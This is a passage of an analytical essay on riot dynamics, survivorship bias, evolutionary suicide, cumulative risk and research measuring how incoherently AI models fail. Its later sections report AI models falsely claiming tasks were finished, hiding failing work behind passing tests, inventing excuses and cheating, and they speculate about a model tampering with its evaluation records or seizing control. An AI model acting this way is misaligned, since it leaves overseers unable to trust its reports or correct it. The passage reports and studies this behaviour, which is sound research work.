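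In the full model, nearby riots influence a town more than distant ones do. With fewer than ten adjustable parameters and a count of the young men in each place who had left school without a diploma, it closely reproduces the course of the riots across the country. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues found that almost everywhere, rioting rose once and then fell smoothly, with hardly any rebound.

For the Paris region, the fitted value of ω is 0.26 per day. A rioter therefore stays active for about four days on average, and once nobody new joins, the number of incidents halves every 2.7 days. Incidents fell back to their pre-riot level rather than to zero, since people in France burn around 100 vehicles on an ordinary day.

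#### What the fits cannot distinguish

The good fit doesn't show why the rioters stopped, because the rate ω, which the model treats as constant, combines arrests, policing, fear, fatigue and anything else that takes people off the streets. The researchers also estimated the number of potential rioters rather than counting them. They assumed it was proportional to the number of young men without diplomas, and chose the proportion that best fitted the incidents.

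The same curve can have very different explanations, because the growth rate depends only on the difference between βP and ω. Suppose incidents first increase at a rate of 0.30 per day and later decrease at 0.20 per day. If ω stayed at 0.26, βP must have fallen from 0.56 to 0.06, which would mean that the riot exhausted itself because nearly everyone willing to join already had. But βP could also have stayed at 0.56 while the police raised ω from 0.26 to 0.76, ending the riot with most of the potential rioters still at home.

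Assuming that ω is constant means choosing between these explanations before fitting the model. *Opposing Forces Diffusion Model* makes the opposite choice, describing unrest as a contest between a force that spreads it and a repressive force that curtails it, and also reports a good fit to data. The American cases that started this line of research are no easier to interpret, because soldiers went into all three cities.

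Daily records of what the police did in each town might help. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues compiled 2,563 records of arrests for a later study of whether arrests deterred rioters.

### Fatigue, lack of targets or the police

Berestycki, Nadal and Rodríguez, three members of the French team, had earlier written in *A model of riots dynamics* (2015) that the reasons why riots end are "quite unclear". They point out that the French riots were already declining strongly when the government introduced its toughest measures, including an evening curfew, so the curfew can't have started the decline. Ordinary policing might have, since officers had been on the streets and making arrests from the beginning.

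Lack of targets is a less likely explanation for why the riots ended in France as a whole. *Analysis of a model for the dynamics of riots* (2015) includes a ceiling on rioting partly because there are only so many cars and buildings to destroy. France had about 30 million cars, and most of them survived. But rioters who never leave their own neighbourhood could run short of targets much sooner.

#### The London police deployment

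The riots in England in August 2011 provide a better test, because the number of police rose suddenly. Rioting broke out in north London on Saturday 6 August, two days after police shot and killed Mark Duggan there. By Monday night there was serious disorder in 22 London boroughs, and about 6,000 officers were on duty (Hussain, 2011, *Mayor backs MPS over London riots as full costs emerge*). The next day the prime minister, David Cameron, promised 16,000 (Eaton, 2011, *Cameron promises "16,000 officers tonight"*).

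Mail & Guardian's *London on lockdown to prevent new riots* (2011) reported a much calmer night in London, and four nights of rioting in England followed by three quieter days.

A parliamentary committee concluded that "flooding the streets with police" finally worked, according to UK Parliament's *Home Affairs Committee concludes police failed to appreciate magnitude of riot task* (2011). Reading the Riots, a research project that interviewed rioters, also found that the greater police presence was the major factor in persuading people to stay at home, according to The Week's *How the 2011 London riots unfolded*.

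The speed at which the London riots ended also suggests that the police made a difference. Berestycki and colleagues describe the riots as growing for four days and then stopping almost at once on the fifth. At the rate of decline fitted to the Paris region, a riot that nobody new was joining would still have 77 percent as many incidents a day later. If ordinary fatigue alone ended the London riots, rioters there must have tired much faster than those in Paris.

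But this is one sudden change in one city, and other things changed too. London rioters said they stopped because of boredom, a lack of targets, bad weather, fear of the police, or an appeal for peace by the father of a man who died in the riots. The appeal can't explain the calm on Tuesday night, because the father made it in Birmingham on Wednesday, but the other reasons could have contributed.

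On the night that police filled London, there was serious rioting in Manchester and Birmingham. If people across England had lost interest, those cities should have been quiet too. The comparison is rough, because the rioting in Manchester was the city's first that week, whereas London had already had three nights of it, so Londoners had more reason to be tired.

In *A mathematical model of the London riots and their policing*, Davies, Fry and colleagues modelled how different police arrangements might have changed the disorder. The model reproduces the general pattern of the riots, but it assumes that police deter rioters, so it can't show independently that police deterred them.

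The police probably shortened the London riots. Both the number of officers and their willingness to act seem to have mattered. The Conversation's *Police anger after they cop the blame for English riots* describes how the police kept rioters out of one shopping district, and the rioters moved to nearby streets with fewer officers. Too few officers can therefore spread a riot that a larger number would stop.

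#### After the streets are quiet

A riot that the police suppress may start again when they leave. In a model by Berestycki and colleagues, rioting depends on an underlying level of social tension. Measures that reduce only the rioting don't work, because incidents start to increase again while tension remains high.

*Crime deterrence* (2014) found a significant drop in riot-related crimes across London in the six months after the riots, and attributes the drop partly to the severe sentences that courts gave to rioters. This is evidence about what prevented another riot, but it doesn't explain why the first one ended.

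The English riots did little harm on a national scale, but five people died and about a hundred families lost their homes. In the United States, *Urban Riots* counts 34 deaths in Los Angeles in 1965, and 43 in Detroit and 24 in Newark in 1967. Police officers and soldiers killed most of those who died in Detroit, so the response that helped end the riot also did much of the irreversible harm.

Most American riots of that period were far less deadly, and they usually died down or were stopped by police within days. But new riots kept breaking out for years, with more than 700 between 1964 and 1971.

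## What a record of survived episodes can show

The United States survived all of those 700 or so riots, but that doesn't show it would have survived the next one. If each riot had a one in 1,000 chance of setting off something the country couldn't recover from, the country would still have had an even chance of getting through 700 of them. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 700 survived episodes rule out only risks above about 1 in 230 per episode.

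Even that assumes a disaster would have appeared in the record. A disaster that kills everyone who could have recorded it would not.

### Records kept by survivors

Suppose a researcher tests whether a diet is good for the heart by studying ten centenarians who follow it. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because anyone who had died of one could not have been in the sample. The philosopher Teruji Thomas uses this example of survivorship bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

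A historian who studies how plagues ended by looking only at towns that survived will have the same problem. The usual remedy is to choose the cases before knowing their outcomes, as in the study of doubling share prices. Otherwise the result depends on who compiled the list, as the crash rate among invasive species depends on which populations ecologists count.

A record can still include disasters if the group keeping it isn't the group being harmed. Biologists could record the extinction of the Guam flycatcher because the brown tree snakes that caused it don't threaten people, but nobody would be left to record human extinction.

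### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this gap leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters. Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption with a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years. If it happens, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving.

Imagine 1,000 planets in this position. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so geologists can study the rocks on 550 planets. They will find traces of an eruption on only 50 of these, or one in 11. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

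In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it,

share of surviving planets with a past disaster = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, this share also approaches zero, whatever the value of P. People on a surviving planet would find no such disaster in their record, even if it had been very likely. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe them out.

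The anthropic shadow is the range of disasters too severe and too recent for any observer to find in their own past. "Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" suggests that the record of impact craters may show its effect. Very large craters are missing from recent times, with one clear exception, the 65-million-year-old crater at Chicxulub in Mexico. But very large impacts are rare, so there would probably be few recent ones even without the shadow.

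The argument applies to hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from Earth's own history, such as impacts, giant eruptions and nearby exploding stars. For impacts, astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting the asteroids still in orbit.

### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow is irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepts that survivors will tend to find unusually few disasters in their past. But their survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and he shows that these two effects cancel.

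Suppose a planet's inhabitants have survived for 22 periods, and their geologists find traces of two eruptions. As before, people have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. The geologists want to know whether the true chance of an eruption is one in 11 per period, as their record suggests, or one in two. (These figures are invented, but the method is Thomas's.)

- Among planets where people survive, 28 percent of those with a true chance of one in two will have had exactly two eruptions, compared with 2 percent of those with a true chance of one in 11. This favours the higher chance by about 15 to 1, and it is the effect that the shadow argument relies on.
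- But with a true chance of one in two, people survive all 22 periods only about twice in a million attempts. With a chance of one in 11, they survive 15 percent of the time. This favours the lower chance by about 79,000 to 1.

The combined evidence favours one in 11 by about 5,200 to 1. The geologists would get the same figure if they ignored their own survival and treated the record as 22 tosses of a coin that landed heads twice. This is because, given two eruptions, the chance that both were survivable is 1 percent, however common eruptions are.

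The factor of 5.5 is therefore correct as the ratio of a known true chance to the frequency that survivors should expect to find. But it doesn't follow that people who know only the frequency should multiply it by 5.5 to estimate the true chance.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already made a similar objection, using a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. Yet if her survival were no evidence of which gun she picked, on the grounds that she could never have observed her own death, she would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second round.

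The disagreement is about whether people on Earth are like the centenarians. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would have been good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that our position is closer to that of the random group. He imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth's volcanoes and would have existed whatever they did. She can surely treat the survival of life on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about the volcanoes, and his being Jack rather than Jill has no bearing on them.

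This is persuasive, but Thomas acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed view of how to reason about chances when the number of observers depends on the outcome. The forum post also finds one case in which the shadow would remain, where there are a great many inhabited planets and people must reason as if they were picked at random from only those observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Philosophers call such a group a reference class, and the post finds no good reason to choose one so narrow. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, study what life on Earth implies about life elsewhere, and find that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. If the same is true of extinction risk, it counts against an effect that appears only with a narrow class.

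The shadow argument is still right about what survivors will see, and its warning applies fully to any sample assembled from survivors. But a long history of survival is evidence of low risk. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found that this record favours an annual natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. They worried that observer selection could make such estimates misleading, but Thomas argues that the figure still holds.

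Both sides' models assume that the risk stays the same over time. Humanity's survival of 200,000 years of volcanoes is evidence about the risk from volcanoes, but hardly about the risk from a process that began last year.

### The oxygen that microbes released

Some planless processes have done enormous harm to other life and left traces people can study. The oldest candidate began when the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen as waste. All earlier life had lived without oxygen, which can damage cells that have no defences against it.

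For a long time, oxygen didn't build up in the atmosphere because it reacted with other substances. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* reports evidence of temporary rises in atmospheric oxygen up to 2.9 billion years ago. About 2.45 billion years ago, the level rose by several orders of magnitude. An observer just before this rise could have pointed to earlier rises that had reversed on their own.

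Scientists disagree about how much life the oxygen killed. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction "one of the most disastrous biological events" in the planet's history and puts the new oxygen pressure at around 150 millimetres of mercury, close to today's level. Other accounts give a much smaller rise. *The hard steps model* puts oxygen at probably about 1 percent of the atmosphere, compared with 21 percent today, and *Adaptation to life on land at high O2* describes levels that stayed low for almost two billion years. Even a little oxygen could have killed many microbes, but a smaller rise would have left more places where others could survive.

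Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, think the evidence for a mass extinction of microbes is scant, but that it is reasonable to infer that a great many died. Microbes seldom leave fossils that researchers can assign to a species, so the evidence is mostly indirect. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports far more diverse communities in oxygen-free conditions than in nearby water exposed to oxygen, and argues that oxygen has curtailed ancient lineages. But a comparison of two modern habitats can't show how many species died out more than two billion years ago.

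Life as a whole survived the rise of oxygen. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* argues that the first oxygen producers probably coped by reusing systems that happened to protect them. Microbes that can't grow in oxygen still live in places without it, including the guts of mammals, as *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut* notes. But those that once lived on the surface have never regained that habitat. The oxygen may also have removed methane and other gases that kept the planet warm, helping to cause ice ages in which ice reached almost to the equator.

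This case contradicts the frequency premise as well as the ordering premise, because photosynthesis never stopped. Unlike a tumour, which depends on the body it damages, cyanobacteria needed nothing from the microbes they poisoned, so killing those microbes did not slow photosynthesis.

Land plants may have done something similar. Algeo and Shen think their spread probably triggered two of the five largest known mass extinctions, in the late Ordovician and late Devonian periods. On this account, plants sped up the weathering of rock, which washed nutrients into the sea. The nutrients fed huge blooms of algae, and the water lost its oxygen. The explanation fits most of the evidence, but nobody has clearly shown that an important new group of plants appeared just before either extinction. If it is right, the plants did most of their damage to marine life and went on spreading.

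### When selection destroys the population

Natural selection can favour traits that drive a population extinct, a process biologists call evolutionary suicide. A trait spreads if its carriers do better than those around them, even if the whole population shrinks as a result.

Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, show how a pathogen could do this to itself by destroying its host. In their model, hosts meet equally often however rare they become, as Tasmanian devils roughly do when they mate. The model works as follows:

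1. A pathogen settles in a host population. Infected hosts die sooner, and may also have fewer young. The pathogen's virulence is the extra death rate it causes.
2. A mutant strain appears with slightly different virulence. More virulent strains infect new hosts faster, but they also kill their current hosts sooner.
3. The mutant spreads if it gains new infections faster than it loses infected hosts. Any fall in host births doesn't count against it, because every strain suffers equally from the shortage of young hosts.
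4. The mutant replaces the old strain, the host population settles at a new size, and another mutant appears.
5. Eventually virulence may pass a critical value beyond which births no longer make up for deaths. Infection doesn't fade as the hosts become scarce, so hosts and pathogen die out together.

Virulence can pass the critical value by rising or by falling. When it falls, infected hosts live longer and infect more others. If infected hosts have few young, the population may then no longer replace itself. Boldin and Kisdi find this especially worrying when a pathogen jumps to a new species, because it may be very virulent at first and then evolve to be milder.

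In one of Boldin and Kisdi's examples, infected hosts have half as many young as healthy ones. When few hosts die of other causes, a mild strain evolves to a virulence of 0.84 and stays there, and the hosts survive. When Boldin and Kisdi raise the death rate from other causes, as a food shortage might, the critical value becomes about 0.85, and even a mild strain evolves past it. A host and its pathogen could therefore coexist for thousands of years, with nothing in that record to warn of extinction, until a change unrelated to the disease led the pathogen to wipe them both out.

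This is a mathematical result, not an observed extinction. It also depends on contact staying frequent as the hosts become rare. If contact falls towards zero instead, evolutionary suicide can't happen in this model unless small populations have some further disadvantage, such as difficulty finding mates.

The hosts in Boldin and Kisdi's examples decline smoothly to zero. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) describe a more abrupt kind of evolutionary suicide, in which a trait evolves to a point where the population's stable state disappears and the population collapses. Real cases of either kind would be hard to find, because every living species descends from populations that avoided both.

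### A small risk taken many times

Small risks add up over repeated episodes, as they did over repeated actions at the power plant. If each episode has a 0.1 percent chance of crossing an irreversible threshold, and the episodes are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

The cumulative risk depends heavily on whether the episodes are independent. Suppose instead that the 0.1 percent expresses doubt about whether processes of this kind can cross the threshold at all, so there is a one in 1,000 chance that every episode is disastrous, and otherwise none is. The chance of disaster over 1,000 episodes is then still only 0.1 percent, and surviving the first episode shows that none of the others will be disastrous. Most real risks probably fall between this case and full independence.

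One reply is that people learn from small failures, so the risk per episode should fall. How much this helps depends on how quickly they learn. Each row of the table starts with a risk of 0.1 percent per episode.

| Change in the risk per episode | Risk on the 1,000th episode | Chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 63% |
| Halves after every 100 episodes | 0.0002% | 18% |
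| Falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, after every 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| Rises by a tenth after every 100 | 0.24% | 80% |

If the risk keeps halving, the total never rises much above 18 percent. More than half of that comes from the first 100 episodes, before the first halving. In the third row, people also keep learning, but more and more slowly, and the total keeps rising. It reaches 62 percent after a million episodes and eventually approaches 100 percent.

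Episodes can also become more frequent. If there are 100 in the first year and the number doubles every year while the risk per episode halves, the yearly risk stays at about 10 percent. The total risk over ten years is again 63 percent, even though each episode in the tenth year is about 500 times safer than one in the first.

### What people learn from near misses

The last row of the table describes complacency, in which people treat each lucky escape as a reason to relax. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found signs of this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. When the mission had escaped failure only by luck, people rated the manager almost as highly as when nothing had gone wrong. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

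In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

Given these findings, steady halving is an optimistic assumption, especially in industries less closely watched than aviation. Insulating foam had hit space shuttles on many flights that landed safely, and NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, foam knocked a hole in Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

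## How incoherent AI failures are, and what that shows

Researchers can give an AI model the same task thirty times and compare the results, whereas NASA could not repeat Columbia's launch to see how often foam would damage the wing. Repeating the task lets researchers measure how similar the model's failures are, and so how well the burnout argument's description of incoherent AI fits real systems.

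### The survey behind the hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein's theory that smarter entities behave less coherently began with a 2023 survey of people's opinions. Four volunteers chose 60 entities from among AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. None of the rankers knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entities that the first group ranked as smarter were those that the second group ranked as less coherent.

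The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The question also combined having one simple goal with not undermining oneself, though an entity can do either without the other. A company with a thousand products has more goals than a thermostat, but it may pursue them all efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may judge a clever animal incoherent only because they don't understand what it is doing. In any case, his formula for effective capability allows a less coherent entity to be the more effective one.

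### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual results scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

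incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two systems each control the temperature of a greenhouse. One always makes it 2 degrees too warm. The other makes it 2 degrees too warm or 2 degrees too cold, equally often.

| Error in degrees | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 or −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

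If the plants respond only to the average temperature over a month, the second system's errors cancel out. But if 2 degrees too cold means frost, the seedlings die on the first cold night, and a later warm night doesn't revive them. The errors cancel only if the harm can be undone. The coherent system is safer here because it never causes frost and a gardener can correct it by turning the thermostat down 2 degrees.

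Incoherence helps more when errors add up gradually. Suppose each action adds an error of 2 units to a running total, and the damage becomes irreversible once the total is 20 units off in either direction. A system that always errs by +2 reaches that point in 10 actions. One that errs by +2 or −2 at random takes 100 actions on average. If the threshold is 200 units away, the first system takes 100 actions and the second averages 10,000. People would have far longer to notice the incoherent system's errors, but it would eventually cross the threshold too if nobody corrected it.

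### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested frontier models of summer 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models attempted each task at least 30 times.

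Errors on multiple-choice questions have no numerical size, so the researchers measured distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the average distance between that average and the individual answers. The researchers got similar results with another measure of distance.

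When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. (They chose this example because its variance was among the highest.)

#### Longer reasoning

Their most robust finding was that incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer attempts were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than the median. Changing a model's settings to allow more reasoning had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

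The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the correlation may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. It would still help someone decide how far to trust a long answer, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes models fail incoherently.

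#### Larger models

Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

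The researchers also built an artificial test in which they knew the goal exactly. The goal was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 paths from an optimiser, a program that moves towards that point step by step, and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate its steps. Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points.

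Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. These models always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

Incoherence can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 50 to 5 while variance falls from 50 to 20, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, although the total error has fallen by three quarters.

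#### Averaging several attempts

Averaging a model's answers reduces incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers cuts incoherence from 50 percent to about 3 percent and nearly halves the total error.

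Averaging 32 attempts works for questions because the model can start over each time, but an AI running a power plant can't undo its actions and try again.

### What a high score means

On a test that a model either passes or fails, the formula becomes very simple. If the model passes in a share p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). So

incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

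For a single test, incoherence is therefore the pass rate, so a model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. A high score means that trying again would probably work, but it doesn't mean that the failures differ from one another. Two models with the same pass rate get the same score, even if one deletes the same file every time it fails and the other fails in a new way each time. This affects the software results, because Hägele and colleagues scored each repair by which tests it passed.

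*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with the multiple-choice results. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets an incoherence of 1, the maximum. A model that answers correctly once and gives the same wrong answer the other eight times gets 0.125. As long as a model's most common answer is correct, its score is close to 1 even if all its wrong answers are identical.

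Over many questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. A better model can therefore score higher while varying less. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each (the figures are invented):

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 40 | 5 |
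| Questions it usually gets right | 60, with 2 errors in 10 | 95, with 1 error in 10 |
| Answers that differ from its most common one | 120 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 520 | 145 |
| Incoherence | 23% | 66% |

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures in all three model families. This counts against the idea that larger models are less consistent overall, but it doesn't contradict the original result, which was about inconsistency's share of the error, not its amount.

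*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) studied questions on which a model's most common answer was wrong, and found that its wrong answers to a given question were often all the same. Choosing questions this way favours agreement, so the result is weaker evidence about questions a model usually gets right. Still, many of these failures were not incoherent in the sense that matters to the burnout argument, because the model went wrong in the same way on repeated attempts.

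### Repeated tests on newer models

A model may answer the same question differently because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference, and neither makes the model incoherent. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, then used another AI model to sort the answers into incompatible positions.

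Sixteen ordinary chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question, on a measure where two positions held equally often count as 2. Depending on the model, all 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71 to 94 percent of the questions.

Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. AI safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI, but a dangerous model that arose in some other way could be far more coherent.

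These results don't show that the newest models are coherent in general, because the questions were short, the models had no tools, and 20 attempts can miss a rare contradiction. Results vary more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that even the best agents often failed tasks they could solve. In *ScienceIDE* (September 2026), a study of scientific programming tasks, 28 percent of model-task pairs included both successes and failures within three attempts. Google's Gemini changed its result on 33 of 85 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra on only 8.

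*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18 percent for GPT-Sol to 46 percent for Claude Sonnet. The Sonnet estimate is unstable, because a separate round of tests over a wider set of tasks gave 25 percent.

In that wider set, Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 of them every time, another 12 only sometimes, and 63 never. It succeeded in 19.3 percent of all attempts, so about nine in ten of its failures were on tasks it failed all five times. Its incoherence by the pass-or-fail formula was only about 4 percent, presumably because many of the tasks were too hard for it. But the formula counts only passes and failures, so the score would be the same even if Sonnet had failed a task in five different ways.

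Models of similar ability can fail in different ways within a single attempt. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, attributes 76 to 89 percent of the GPT models' reasoning failures to "wrong beliefs applied consistently". When Claude failed, it more often explored at length without committing to a course of action.

### Objections to the conclusions

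Hägele and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. They expect these to be bigger problems than a capable AI that coherently pursues a goal nobody trained it for.

Critics object that errors on these tests reveal little about dangerous systems. A child who always writes that seven times eight is 54 is consistently wrong without trying to be, and a small model's bias may likewise reflect a lack of ability rather than a goal. None of the models in the optimiser experiment was pursuing a harmful goal. A co-author of the paper replied that trends in small models have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments about superhuman AI. Such trends are a reasonable basis for predicting how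 error will divide between bias and variance on similar tasks, but they don't show which kind of error would do the most damage.

A model that hid a wrong goal during testing is a harder case. The same author answered that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome its makers didn't want. That follows from the definition, but a test records that outcome only if the model produces it during the test.

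The measure may also combine failures that need different remedies. One critic distinguishes between a model losing track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, acting without looking up something it could have checked, and weighing the relevant facts badly despite having them all. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should help with the first failure, and prompting the model to ask for information should help with the second. The third comes from what the model has learned to value. The critic expects lost instructions to explain most of the rise in incoherence over long tasks. If so, well-timed reminders might prevent many of these failures.

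Jennifer Kinne, writing in Tech Policy Press, accepts the measurements but argues that the policy conclusion doesn't follow from them. She worries that a model's answers could gradually drift from reality while staying consistent with each other. This would show up as growing bias only if someone kept comparing the answers with the truth. A hospital that tests a system once and then checks only that its output looks normal could miss the drift. Kinne has a commercial interest, since she founded a company that sells a method for detecting such drift, but the gap she describes is real.

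Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is of little use for studying open-ended goals, because it needs a correct answer to compare with, and that they didn't investigate why incoherence rises. After the criticism, they revised their account to stress that they had measured only how errors divide between bias and variance, and they renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

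The researchers mention another limit that matters more for the burnout argument. Bias can come from a model failing to learn its training goal, or from the training goal being wrong. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias may shrink towards zero, but the second kind remains. A model that perfectly learned a badly chosen goal would have an incoherence of zero. They believe their tests had no serious flaw of this kind, so their results don't show how models fail when the training goal is wrong.

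### Failures that point the same way without a plan

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks training has already gone wrong in this way. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that when he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 long, difficult tasks that were hard to check, they often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, or cheated without making this clear. He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, because the models seem to aim at looking successful, sometimes at the expense of succeeding.

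In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script reported a failure, but the model told Greenblatt the task was done. In another, he asked a model to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. When he tried to make a model work through a checklist before stopping, it invented time limits as an excuse. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

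Greenblatt attributes most of the behaviour to "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training". If the people or programs scoring a model's work can't easily tell good work from work that merely looks good, training may reward many separate habits that make work look better. He doesn't think the models have a secret goal or are deliberately sabotaging his work. They usually admitted the problem when he asked directly, which counts against a consistent plan to deceive him.

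Much of this behaviour is planless by the definition used here, since nothing directs the separate habits towards the harm they do together. But it isn't incoherent, because the habits all push the same way. How incoherent it appears depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose a model attempts a task three times. It skips a test the first time, invents an excuse the second, and presents a simulation as a real result the third. The failures look incoherent if the researcher compares methods, because each one is different. But if the researcher measures how much the model overstated its progress, and the overstatements were 1, 2 and 3 points, the average squared error is about 4.7. Bias² accounts for 4 of that, so incoherence is only 14 percent.

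*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found the same pattern in poker, where researchers could check every decision. It analysed about 1,900 decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's errors had several causes, and none dominated. In one hand, the model correctly stated a rule that called for a raise, then overrode it because its cards seemed marginal. Yet almost all the errors were in the same direction. A model that was merely bad at comparing numbers would have erred about equally in both directions.

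Tests are less likely to expose an incoherent model if it is apparent-success-seeking, meaning it has a general habit of making its work look good. This habit can hide many different failures without the model planning to hide any of them. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers also missed cheating, partly because they accepted the account of the work given by the model they were reviewing. Engineers who relied on such reviews would respond later, and the harm could grow in the meantime.

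His evidence comes mainly from his own use of two models, on tasks that were harder and less supervised than most people's. He heard that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had less of this problem. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for the two he used. He expected it to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge, including much of the research needed to make AI safe.

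He also describes how the tendency could become dangerous. Companies may train models on longer tasks whose results become clear only after months. A model might then learn to protect its apparent success, for example by tampering with the records people use to judge it. If it were capable enough, taking control from those people could be the most reliable way to keep looking successful. This is speculative, but it means that a failure that starts without a plan could later develop one.

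### Why incoherent does not mean self-limiting

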